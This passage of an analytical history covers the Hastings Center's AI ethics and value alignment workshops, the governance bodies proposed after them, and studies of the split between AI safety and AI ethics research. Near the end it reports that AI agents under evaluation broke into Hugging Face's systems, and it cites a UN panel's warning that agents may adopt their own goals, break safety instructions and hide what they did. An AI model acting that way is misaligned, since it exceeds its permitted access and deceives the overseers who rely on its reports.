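Marchant and Wallach also wanted companies to examine their own products before release. Many countries require ethical review of research on human subjects, and a 2017 US government compilation listed more than 1,000 laws, regulations and guidelines in 126 countries. AI often does not undergo this kind of review because engineers may develop a care robot without trying it on patients, or train a program on an existing database. The first people affected are then the customers, who in effect become test subjects without giving informed consent.

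The proposed remedy was a technology review board in each company, which would consider a product's effects on society as well as the ethics of the research. For the care robot, the board might ask what would happen if every robot failed during the same power cut, who would be responsible, whether the robot's data were fair and private, and how patients' lives would change if robots replaced most human visits. Such questions can reveal problems that ordinary testing misses. Wallach and Marchant mention a loan-approval system that discriminated by race although the applicants' records did not state their race.

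The board would continue to monitor a product after release, because a machine that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did in the tests. Marchant and Wallach also proposed a consortium of companies to set testing standards and certify the systems that met them.

They knew that companies easily lose or ignore reports from review boards, so each board would include an AI ethics officer with the power to take concerns to management and the board of directors. This is a sensible safeguard when managers do not know about a problem, but a weaker one when they know and want to go ahead, since the officer would have no stated power to stop a release. The company would presumably also choose and pay the officer.

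### Roscoe on trust

A company's internal review board does not by itself give outsiders a reason to believe its conclusions. David Roscoe, the workshops' lay participant, addressed this problem in his essay for the final report, arguing that the growth of trust between the people who make AI and everyone else would affect society far more than the speed of technical progress.

Roscoe began with the questions customers would ask, such as whether a product was safe, whether it treated people fairly and whether anyone could explain its decisions. All the participants agreed that the AI community should take the lead on these questions, because they expected this to work much better than immediately trying to pass rigid laws. Roscoe was encouraged by the Partnership on AI, in which six large American technology companies had invited more than 80 civic and advocacy organisations to work with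 them. He also warned that these companies were competing for enormous wealth and power, and that neither their rivals nor the public fully trusted them.

He did not think industry standards alone could settle how much surveillance people should accept, who should benefit from AI, or what to do if it destroyed large numbers of jobs. Governments also needed to take part in those decisions, but policymakers understood much less about AI than its makers did, and the gap was growing. In the United States, general distrust among industry, government and citizens made cooperation even harder.

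Roscoe's last concern was that people might trust machines too much. A lonely patient may feel cared for by a robot that feels nothing in return. He called present AI "essentially sociopathic" and reported that some people wanted to restrict emotionally manipulative machines until researchers had solved value alignment. That would give alignment research a more immediate purpose than controlling superintelligence.

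He saw the proposed system of global soft governance mainly as a way to build trust. This is perhaps the best case for a GCC that cannot punish anyone, since it could still tell the public what companies had promised and how well they were keeping their word. To do so reliably, however, it would need to see what happened inside the companies. Marchant and Wallach left open whether a GCC would have broad executive powers, so it might have had to rely on whatever the companies chose to show it, and the public would still have had to trust the companies.

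### The questions at the Carnegie Council

Members of the audience challenged the governance plan when Wallach, Russell, Rossi, Selman and Roscoe presented the project at the Carnegie Council in December 2018. James Starkman asked whether companies and governments would override any standards to stay ahead of their competitors. Russell had already given the audience reason to think they would, estimating the value of human-level AI at $15,000 trillion and doubting that the people in the room could stop others from pursuing it.

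Selman replied that foundations were paying for AI projects with social aims, such as using satellite images to map poverty in Africa. Rossi, who worked for IBM, said large companies increasingly felt responsible for finding and solving problems in their technology, though nobody could expect the same effort from small start-ups. Russell argued that human-level AI would remove most reasons for competition by producing enough of almost everything except land. He told Chinese audiences that they could have "a dominant share of a nonexistent pie" or a fair share of an infinite one. He did not know whether governments would see it this way.

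None of these replies fully answers Starkman. Money for mapping poverty does not stop another company from releasing an unsafe product, and the start-ups that cannot afford much ethical review may also be under the most pressure to sell quickly. Russell's infinite pie would arrive only after someone had built human-level AI, but companies are tempted to cut corners before then.

Mark Duncan of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs asked how soft governance could make new technologies comply with the law of armed conflict and with less measurable principles, such as the equality of states. Roscoe had said the project was looking for guardrails, not stop signs, but Duncan thought the UN would probably prefer "stop signs, seatbelts, maybe a moat on either side of the road".

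Wallach conceded that a new international body would have little direct enforcement power, at least at first. He expected some technical standards to take hold anyway, particularly those of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, but thought ethical standards would be harder. He suggested starting with the broad principles people already agree on, which he believed were more numerous than people usually admit. Russell brought up the rule on autonomous weapons that he wanted AAAI to adopt, and Roscoe accepted that there might be room for "a few stop signs".

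Duncan found a serious weakness in the plan. The FTC, insurers and product liability suits can put pressure on a company that sells care robots, but they have little influence over an army that uses autonomous weapons. A government can refuse to buy weapons that break a code, but it may want to break the code itself.

Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, a professor at The New School in New York, asked how human rights advocates and people from the Global South would be heard if rich companies and powerful governments wrote the rules. Wallach shared her concern and said that a congress dominated by Europe and America, powerful corporations or even "sometimes patronizing NGOs" would not have solved the problem. He asked the audience to suggest people who should attend.

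Rossi offered two partial remedies, the Partnership on AI and a European Commission expert group. The Partnership included UNICEF and Human Rights Watch, but no policymakers. The Commission's group of 52 people included consumer associations and ethicists, but it dealt only with Europe. Wallach's request for names was reasonable, and probably necessary, given the workshops' narrow membership. But it meant that people from the Global South had little part in designing the plan before being invited to join it.

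### Soft law and the laws that followed

Marchant predicted in the final report that there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI "for some time" unless a disaster provoked it. Recent developments supported his prediction. In April 2018 the European Commission had promised guidelines instead of new rules, and a committee of the British House of Lords had recommended a voluntary code. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) confirms that soft law was at first the main way of governing AI, and describes a later mixture of voluntary measures and binding law.

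The European Union's AI Act, a broad law that bans some uses of AI and regulates others, came into force in August 2024. In the United States, several states have passed narrower laws for developers of the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes three of them. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar law takes effect in Illinois at the start of 2027 and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm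 Morrison Foerster (2026).

Under the state laws, developers still write their own safety frameworks, as in the soft law approach. But a large developer can no longer avoid scrutiny by promising nothing, as the care robot company's rival could. Independent audits also give outsiders better reason to trust a company than a review board chosen by the company does. The three laws cover only large developers of advanced models, however, so they would leave a small manufacturer of care robots to voluntary codes and ordinary safety and liability law.

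Marchant had expected some soft law to "harden" into regulation as people gained experience with it. He noted that California's legislature had already passed a resolution supporting the 23 Asilomar principles, which were agreed at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017. Gutierrez wrote in Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021) that governments sometimes use soft law to tell people that hard law is coming. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* also predicts that voluntary principles will shape later regulation, and recommends combining them with enforceable rules.

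These developments support Marchant's forecast better than they support the GCC's rule that legislation should come last. Soft law did come first, and was probably the only option in 2018. But a voluntary code cannot compel an unwilling company to report an accident within 72 hours, and legislators can know this before a serious accident happens. A better rule might have been to start with soft law where the risks were small or poorly understood, and to legislate early where a single failure could do great harm.

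Coordination is still needed even with binding laws, but no permanent body followed the congress that was supposed to provide it. Companies may now have to report to different authorities by different deadlines. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* describes international oversight as inconsistent and fragmented, and notes that no comprehensive international registry of AI incidents exists. The clearing house that Marchant and Wallach proposed would have been well suited to keeping one.

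## What the project produced and what it changed

The governance proposals came closest to the publications the Hastings Center had promised in its grant application. In 2019 Wallach and Marchant published a short paper on the international governance of AI and robotics in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal. The Center had promised a short version of the project's whole research and policy agenda in a journal of this kind, but the paper covers only governance and leaves out the dispute between value alignment and machine ethics that had occupied the second workshop.

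The full agenda was supposed to appear as a special report of the *Hastings Center Report*. The Center's list of special reports, which runs to July–August 2025, includes nothing on AI or autonomous machines. The closest title, on the governance of emerging technologies, is dated January–February 2018, before the third workshop met.

In December 2018 the Center released the report Wallach had edited, with "Draft Final Report" on its title page. The Carnegie Council's copy has the same heading, although its file name labels it the final report. The report refers readers to a Section 8 but has only six sections, and it spells one participant's first name two ways.

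The Center did better with public events, holding three after promising two. On 9 December 2016, less than six weeks after the second workshop, three participants spoke at the first event, *Can We Keep Artificial Intelligence Safe, Controllable, and Beneficial?*, in New York, and the Center put a video online. On 4 December 2018, according to its announcement, the Center presented its recommendations at the Carnegie Council at 8 a.m. and at Yale in the afternoon. The Carnegie Council streamed its panel live and published a transcript.

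### The "seminal role"

In the executive summary, Wallach presents the project's main result as helping to create a community of people who work on AI safety and ethics. He writes that the workshops "played a seminal role in catalyzing" a worldwide network, and the Hastings Center repeated the sentence in its news item.

Wallach is more careful further into the report. In the introduction he adds "arguably" and limits the claim to the early stages of work across disciplines. He also concedes that the workshops' part in how people's understanding of the issues evolved is "impossible to measure". On the last page before the list of participants, he acknowledges that a history of the field might not mention the workshops. In 2016 he had told Kumar that the most valuable results of the first workshop "would be hard to quantify".

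The workshops' influence may have been large even if nobody can measure it, but Wallach needs some other reason to call it seminal. His main evidence is the later work of five participants: Francesca Rossi, John Havens, Anja Kaspersen, Kay Firth-Butterfield and Erica Kochi. This evidence is rather weak because he had set out to invite leaders, and people who already lead a field tend to become more prominent as it grows.

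The field was growing fast in those years for reasons that had little to do with the workshops. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formation of AI safety and AI ethics as distinct fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to use AI systems in practice. Rossi told the Carnegie Council audience that the community had come together at San Juan in 2015, and that there was now an event almost every week, "or maybe two every day, like today". She called the workshops one of the paths that had been instrumental in reaching that point.

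Even within its grant round, the project was one of several attempts to bring people together. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists it under conferences and education, alongside computer scientist Moshe Vardi's project on AI and the future of work. The institute recommended $1.5 million for a strategic research centre at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, more than eight times what it recommended for the Hastings Center.

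Apart from Wallach, Bart Selman made the strongest claim for the workshops' influence. He told the same audience that they had been "a big factor" in a dramatic shift among AI researchers, who were now very aware of fairness, transparency and trustworthiness. Selman knew the field well, but he was also a co-chair, speaking at the presentation of the project's findings. Part of the shift must have had other causes, since by Wallach's account algorithmic bias received little or no attention at the first workshop, and Rossi said that people outside the AI community had raised it.

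Giles Alston of Oxford Analytica, a consulting firm, asked the panel whether AI researchers had begun discussing ethics in public because they wanted outside help or because outsiders had pressed them to. Russell thought it was mostly the researchers' doing, because their products had suddenly begun to affect the world and they had no professional standards to fall back on. He added that Wallach had been "the little conscience standing on your shoulder", and Wallach said that he had been pressing them. If Russell was right, a similar community would have formed without the workshops, though it might have included fewer ethicists.

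### Effects on people and institutions

Russell gave the most concrete example. He said that the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which he set up at Berkeley, was partly a result of "the workshop", because some people there had connections with foundations that went on to support the centre. He did not name the people or the foundations.

One possible link is Daniel Dewey, who handled grants at Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy's staff had already read the applications in the 2015 grant round, in which Russell also won a grant. If Dewey was the link, the workshop gave Russell a chance to talk to a funder that already knew something of his work. That could still have made a difference. The centre was a substantial gain for value alignment, and Wallach's list of the project's effects includes nothing comparable for machine ethics.

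Russell also credited the discussions with his view that machines should be uncertain about human objectives. His group already held that view before the first workshop, so the discussions can only have helped him develop it or made him surer of it.

Havens was already executive director of the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems when he came to the first workshop. He told Wallach that the people he met there, including the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, Kaspersen and Yann LeCun, had contributed to his understanding and to the initiative. By 2018 the initiative had more than 1,000 members. Over 200 had contributed to a version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guidance for engineers, which had inspired 14 working groups on technical standards. Wallach adds that many workshop participants sat on the standards committees. Havens's testimony is good evidence that he made useful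 contacts, but it does not show that the initiative would have grown more slowly without them.

The work on children is more clearly connected to the workshop discussions. The third workshop spent a long session drawing up guidelines on children and AI. Kochi, who co-founded UNICEF's innovation unit, attended, and she and Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum then created a joint initiative on the same subject. But the account of this link comes from Wallach, not Kochi, and he writes only that the discussion "contributed toward inspiring" her. The workshops may not have introduced the two women either, since he lists Firth-Butterfield as attending only the first and Kochi only the third.

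Kaspersen said the workshops and the people she met there played a significant role in how her thinking developed. She continued to work with Wallach after the project ended, and in 2021 she was a senior fellow working with him on the Carnegie Council's AI and Equality Initiative. In the council's interview that year, she called him "a mentor of sorts".

Wallach's last example is the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which Rossi proposed and helped to organise. The professional bodies AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery sponsored it. The first meeting, in New Orleans in 2018, had 62 papers on subjects including law, economics and philosophy. The conference is probably the most lasting item on Wallach's list, but its link with the project is weak. Wallach does not claim that Rossi got the idea at Hastings, and he explains that researchers needed a peer-reviewed conference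 across disciplines, which was true with or without the workshops.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, treated AIES as one of the two main venues for AI ethics and collected 833 of its papers. The conference has been less successful at attracting safety researchers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the papers at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found 2,182 safety papers, of which only 63 appeared at AIES or the other two ethics conferences. They defined safety narrowly, as work on risks such as misalignment, misuse or loss of control in highly capable systems, and a wider definition would have counted more papers. Still, most safety researchers evidently publish elsewhere.

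Four of the five people Wallach gave as examples worked for international organisations or standards bodies, the fifth, Rossi, was an AI researcher at IBM, and none was a machine ethicist. The workshops seem to have been most useful to people whose jobs already involved bringing others together and who could use new contacts straight away.

### Joint research

The Hastings Center had also promised that participants would develop joint research projects. The most definite collaboration was Marchant and Wallach's pilot project on governance. Kumar reports that nearly everyone at the first workshop agreed to work on it, and that the IEEE, the Red Cross, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum later agreed to become partners. Wallach told Kumar that he hoped enough of the researchers would learn each other's language to see the value of collaborating, and that he thought he saw "evidence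 of that beginning to take place".

Two years later he was less sure. In the final report he writes that dialogues of this kind have yet to prove effective. He also asks whether the collaborations the project was meant to produce will develop, or whether AI researchers will dismiss social scientists and ethicists as unhelpful.

The report is an example of the difficulty. Two of its six essays have co-authors. Gomes and Selman are both computer scientists, and Wallach and Marchant are an ethicist and a lawyer who had worked together before the project. Vallor and Russell wrote separately about the dispute between their two sides. Vallor later expanded her essay into a 2020 book chapter with Wallach, another machine ethicist.

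In the conclusion, Wallach names no joint project between machine ethicists and value alignment researchers. Such work may have come later, and people do not always record where they met a co-author or first heard an idea. But three two-day meetings left little time to start joint projects, and someone who attended only one had two days to find a partner in a field whose vocabulary they were still learning.

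### How separate the fields are now

Several recent studies have measured a wider division between AI safety and AI ethics, but they are only indirect evidence about the two groups that met at Hastings. Value alignment is normally part of AI safety, but AI ethics covers far more than machine ethics. Of the 4,226 AI ethics papers that Silva and Oduro found, 42% were mainly about fairness and discrimination and 23% about privacy and surveillance. Machine ethics would fit best under normative and philosophical foundations, which had 313 papers, or 7%.

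In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The ethics terms included "machine ethics", while the language model's instructions put value alignment under safety.

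Roytburg and Miller classed authors as pure safety or pure ethics researchers if all their papers matched terms from only one list, and everyone else as "mixed". They report that among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. Random pairing of pure safety and pure ethics researchers would have produced about 50%.

This is a large difference, but the 83.1% seems to leave out the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the people in the network. Roytburg and Miller give separate rates of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These rates imply about 2.77 collaborations within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every collaboration between the two groups. That puts 4.91 out of 5.91 collaborations within a group, which gives 83.1% without counting any mixed authors.

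The mixed authors do not prove that the fields are close, because an author could be labeled mixed because of a single phrase that matched both lists. For example, "transparency" was on the ethics list and "AI transparency" was on the safety list. But the study sets aside half the people in its network, so it cannot show that four-fifths of all collaborations stay within one field. It does show that specialists in safety and specialists in ethics seldom write together.

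Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps from one author to another, where each step joins two people who have written a paper together.

| Pair of authors | Linked within 5 steps | Linked within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5% of the mixed pairs in the bottom row would have been linked within five steps, so the gap is real but not very wide. Ethics researchers were less closely linked to each other than to safety researchers, presumably because AI ethics is scattered across many subjects. At seven steps, the bottom row no longer differed statistically significantly from the average of the other two.

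The links between the fields depend heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this dependence comes from how AI researchers generally collaborate. This pattern offers some support for Wallach's decision to invite leaders, because a few well-connected people in such a network can do a lot to join two fields if they work together.

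Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed the 95.4% that scored low on both as "disengaged". Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

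The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but readers cannot infer an author's motives from a low score. A paper on the internal circuits of a language model may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination. The figure also lacks a comparison with other neighbouring fields, where most papers probably don't discuss the other field either.

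The other 163 papers reveal more about the Hastings dispute. Of these, 59 were attempts to connect the two fields, and 32 were attacks on the other side's approach. About 31% of the papers in each of these groups dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers, and the pattern was similar for methods of learning rewards. Some researchers used a safety method, such as training a reward model, to work on whose values a machine should follow. Others denied that anyone could combine people's conflicting values into a single target. Vallor's two sides had a very similar argument in 2018. The subject Wallach picked does belong to both fields, but researchers from the two still rarely engage with each other on it, and when they do, they often disagree.

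Others have since worked to bring the fields together. Roytburg and Miller presented their study to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose purpose is to cover both. They noted that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Machine ethics has moved closer to value alignment than these figures suggest, largely by adopting its methods. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, call the two "overlapping disciplines" and describe a trend in both towards reinforcement learning, which they complain is sidelining the philosophical literature that used to be more central. If they are right, the ethicists now share a technical language with the AI researchers but have lost some of the philosophy they had hoped to teach them.

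The overlap has not ended separate work. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) reports that research on the ethics of such learning machines has partly diverged from traditional machine ethics. It also argues that artificial moral agents should not be built in isolation from work on AI safety and alignment. Wallach had applied for funding to solve much the same problem ten years earlier.

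## The planned congress and why no standing body followed

Wallach began trying to set up a permanent body in spring 2016, the same season as the first workshop, when he and the diplomat Anja Kaspersen started a project called Building Global Infrastructure for the Governance of AI (BGI4AI). Marchant, Roscoe, Rossi and Russell joined its advisory board. In the final report, Wallach and Marchant explain that the project was meant to set up the first governance coordinating committees (GCCs). The international committee might belong to the United Nations, the IEEE or a new organisation.

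An International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI) was meant to prepare for a standing body. The organisers' accounts differ on when the congress was first proposed. Wallach and Marchant write that BGI4AI proposed it in 2017, but elsewhere in the report Wallach writes that he proposed it at the third workshop in spring 2018. Practical planning probably began in 2018, the year ICGAI gives on its website.

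### From New York to Prague

On 26 September 2018, during the UN General Assembly, about 70 leaders from companies, international bodies and AI organisations met in New York to plan the congress. The hosts included BGI4AI, the UN's data initiative Global Pulse, and the World Technology Network, which gives awards for innovation. Attendees backed a congress in November 2019 and proposed that it move towards establishing an international body to oversee AI governance.

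Wallach and Marchant suggested a fairly narrow agenda, covering bias in algorithms and the difficulty of explaining how they reach decisions. Delegates would draw up preliminary guidelines on when developers could use a system that nobody can fully explain, what tests it should pass first, and where nobody should use such a system at all. Other organisations might already have written suitable guidelines, but mostly in North America and Europe, so the congress would let other countries accept or change them. This was a manageable task for a first meeting, but Wallach and Marchant were less definite about what should come next. They wrote that beginning coordinated monitoring of AI mattered more than whether a new organisation emerged.

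The organisers held another planning meeting during the General Assembly of 2019, but the congress did not take place that November. They had given themselves only 14 months to find a host, money and several hundred participants. The new date was April 2020, although participants in the third workshop had rejected 2020 as too late.

According to the City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress*, up to 450 politicians, scientists and representatives of international institutions were to meet in the city's National Museum from 16 to 18 April. Jim Clark, founder of the World Technology Network, later said that The Hague, Hong Kong and Singapore had also offered to host the congress.

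Expert groups met beforehand to prepare proposals. GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) describes one of these meetings, held in Brussels that February with officials from several departments of the European Commission. Participants discussed four of the planned themes: international governance mechanisms, hard and soft law, international security, and how companies govern themselves. The speakers included John Havens of the IEEE and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. But none of the four themes was about getting machine ethicists and value alignment researchers to work together.

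The organisers did more to address another weakness of the workshops, their narrow membership. Wallach said in *Agile Global Governance*, a Carnegie Council webinar from May 2020, that an anonymous foundation had offered a matching grant to bring people from small nations, indigenous populations and other underserved communities to Prague. The organisers also planned a training session for delegates who knew little about digital technology. China had promised to attend, and the organisers had invited the Chinese diplomat Fu Ying to be a vice-chair.

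The pandemic forced the organisers to postpone the Prague congress six weeks before it was due to open. They first moved it to October 2020, but by May of that year Wallach expected another delay. Digital Watch's *The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI)* gives the later dates as 13 to 15 May 2021. The organisers eventually replaced the Prague meeting with two online sessions, held on 23 March and 13 April 2021.

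The first session covered cooperation between existing initiatives, and the second covered who should have a say in governing AI. In Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution* (2021), Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, pointed out that international forums favour people who can afford to keep attending and speak the right language. Cordel Green, who headed Jamaica's broadcasting regulator, suggested working through organisations that already pursue the UN's development goals, because AI had no mass movement of its own.

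Zlatko Lagumdzija, a computer scientist and former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, wanted an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. He reminded the audience that the UN had created an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and disbanded it six years later, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency was not founded until 1957. He hoped AI would not have to wait as long. His example also shows that such a body can fail, as the first one did amid Cold War rivalry.

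The speakers had time for short talks and questions but not for negotiating guidelines. Wallach said it was sad that they were "limited to making presentations" instead of working on the problems together.

### The Global Governance Network for AI

By 2021, the organisers' main proposal was a Global Governance Network for AI. It came from one of the expert workshops, hosted by Eileen Donahoe of Stanford University's Global Digital Policy Incubator. In Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation*, a transcript of the first online session, Wallach said that 20 to 25 people took part in the workshop, including representatives of governments, Microsoft and Google.

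They assumed that many organisations would continue to share the work of governing AI. They thought these organisations lacked a way to cooperate with each other and with the people whose lives AI would affect. Wallach had explained in the May 2020 webinar that the organisers wanted to find out who was taking responsibility for what, identify the gaps, and see which existing institutions could fill them. This was much the same job as the GCC's.

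The idea of bottom-up representation was more distinctive. Wallach complained of "patronizing inclusivity", in which powerful people decide who will speak for everyone else. He described proposals for groups to form their own networks and elect representatives to international bodies. For example, home-care workers in several countries could elect someone to speak for them about care robots instead of waiting for a company or government to invite one of them.

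Such representatives would probably have more credibility than people the organisers picked. But somebody would still have to decide which networks to recognise and how many seats each should have. A trade union with a million members and an indigenous community of a few thousand might both have a good claim to be heard, but giving each an equal vote would not obviously be fair. Wallach had admitted in 2020 that the organisers could not determine who the congress delegates would be, or whether their numbers would be proportional.

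The network never became a working institution. At the online session, Wallach said it looked very similar to a UN plan for an advisory body on AI with members from government, industry and civil society. He asked whether the UN could make its plan effective, whether other initiatives would have to supplement it, or whether the world needed a new organisation. ICGAI supported the UN plan and contributed to consultations on it. The UN formed an advisory body on AI in October 2023. The ICGAI website describes the congress as an initiative of 2018 to 2021 and lists no further events.

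Wallach also said that his project's ideas had informed the work of the UN panel on digital cooperation, which had recommended such an advisory body. He and others had contributed to that panel, and Amandeep Singh Gill, who attended the Hastings workshops, helped to run its secretariat. These connections make the claim plausible, but it is Wallach's own. The panel reported before the Stanford workshop in early 2020, so the finished network proposal cannot have influenced its recommendation, though earlier versions may have.

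### Later proposals

Wallach had meanwhile tried another route, through the G20 group of large economies. *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, 2022), a policy brief for Saudi Arabia's 2020 presidency of the G20, proposed a permanent G20 committee on AI. Heads of government would sit on it alongside representatives from outside government. It would do much the same work as a GCC, again without direct power of enforcement, and would consult countries outside the G20.

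This gave the GCC an obvious sponsor, but the committee also needed the agreement of governments that were competing over AI. Jelinek and colleagues recognised that asking for such a commitment might prevent the committee from starting. They therefore suggested beginning with a voluntary forum, where the main parties would meet regularly and discuss what a later committee should do. The congress had been meant to serve a similar purpose.

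The Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs and one of the congress's two conveners, gave Wallach and Kaspersen a longer-lasting base. According to Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative*, the two led a programme there from 2019 to 2024 on how AI affects equality. Its 46 former advisers include six people from the Hastings workshops: Missy Cummings, Pascale Fung, Gary Marchant, Gary Marcus, Illah Nourbakhsh and Francesca Rossi. None of the six worked mainly on machine ethics or came from Russell's group at Berkeley, so the programme kept some of the workshops' network together but not the people who had argued over what machines should learn.

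In September 2023 the programme sent the UN's technology envoy a new plan, in Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). Wallach, Kaspersen and their collaborators thought it would take time to create a new global body, so they identified work that could begin at once within an existing neutral organisation. The plan had five parts:

- a neutral technical organisation to identify the most widely accepted laws, standards and practices;
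- a Global AI Observatory to report on AI systems and whether they met agreed standards;
- a body with limited powers to promote compliance;
- a set of methods for certifying systems, which the companies that develop them would not apply themselves;
- freely available technical tools for checking safety and protecting rights.

The observatory would keep four registers. The first would record harmful incidents, and the second would list new and expected uses of AI. The third would track each system's tests, updates and performance in the countries that had used it, and the fourth would record where each system's data and code came from. A health ministry with no AI specialists could check whether a care robot had failed elsewhere.

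The 2023 plan was more specific than the GCC and gave industry less authority. Marchant and Wallach had wanted industry to share in writing standards. The new plan would let companies suggest standards but give them no final say over the standards or their enforcement. One of its supporting essays declared that "the age of self-governance is now over". But the plan did not specify who would pay for the observatory or how it would obtain information that companies wanted to keep secret. Its drafters acknowledged that it left "countless questions" about how to put it into practice. The programme ended the following year without establishing the observatory.

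### The UN panel and dialogue

By 2026 the United Nations had two new institutions that did some of the work Marchant and Wallach had planned for a GCC. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025 and which has 40 experts from all regions. The other is an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes plans for the Dialogue's first meeting, which would bring together governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups in Geneva for two days that July.

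| Job proposed for a GCC | Closest UN counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish all laws, standards and codes in one place | The panel collects scientific evidence for governments, but this is not a register of rules |
| Find gaps and contradictions in oversight | The panel covers governance as one of several subjects |
| Warn about new problems | The panel publishes briefs on urgent subjects |
| Score schemes on their results and on compliance | No clear counterpart |
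| Bring the parties together to negotiate solutions | The dialogue brings them together, but for a short annual meeting on AI in general |

Early warning is the closest match. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of human control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

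Qinghua Lu, a panel member, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but added that such methods might not be enough for more capable agents. Wallach had felt the lack of people with experience of managing dangerous systems in these ways at San Juan in 2015.

In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the panel also warned that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Wallach had discussed the same difficulty in 2020 as the "Collingridge dilemma", after David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

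These similarities do not show that the UN copied the GCC. Anyone trying to govern a fast-changing technology is likely to want early warnings and a place to meet, and many other people had proposed institutions for AI. Wallach's claim about the earlier UN panel on digital cooperation does not establish a link to the 2025 scientific panel either.

The UN bodies also have a mandate from governments, which no GCC ever had. But Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel must satisfy governments without letting them influence its scientific conclusions. A GCC outside government might have stayed independent more easily, but governments could also have ignored it with less difficulty.

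Much of the coordination Marchant and Wallach wanted has still not been done. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) noted that national efforts to govern AI were multiplying, and proposed a roadmap for the dialogue. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expected governance to remain spread across many organisations because only a network could keep up with AI. This supports Wallach's view that AI needed a coordinator more than a single world regulator, but not his hope that a congress could create one.

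### Why no joint research centre appeared

The project left machine ethicists and value alignment researchers without a permanent place to work together, and the congress produced no international coordinating body. The reasons for these two gaps are partly different. The pandemic can help explain what happened to the congress in 2020, but not why the two groups had no joint centre by the end of 2019.

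The grant may explain why no standing body followed. The Hastings Center had not promised a permanent institution, and $180,000 could hardly have covered both the workshops and several years of researchers' pay.

Meetings can help people find money for something larger. Russell said that contacts from a workshop had helped him start his centre at Berkeley, which opened in 2016. The size of the grant therefore explains why the Hastings Center could not set up a joint centre by itself, but not why nobody found the money elsewhere. Wallach does not blame the grant in the final report, so this explanation is an inference from the budget.

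A more convincing explanation is that nobody was responsible for raising that money. Wallach recommended research centres but did not name a university to host one or a person to lead it. The Hastings Center had only a supporting role in the congress that followed. Value alignment, by contrast, had Russell, with his university post, research programme and reason to approach donors.

This too is an inference, because no participant has said that the lack of a leader was decisive. Someone may have looked for money privately and failed, or few researchers may have wanted a joint centre. Wallach reported that AI researchers doubted the ethicists had much to offer, and a director could not have changed that just by opening a centre. The two groups could also meet at conferences and write papers together without a permanent institution. Even so, a centre was unlikely to appear unless someone took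 responsibility for it.

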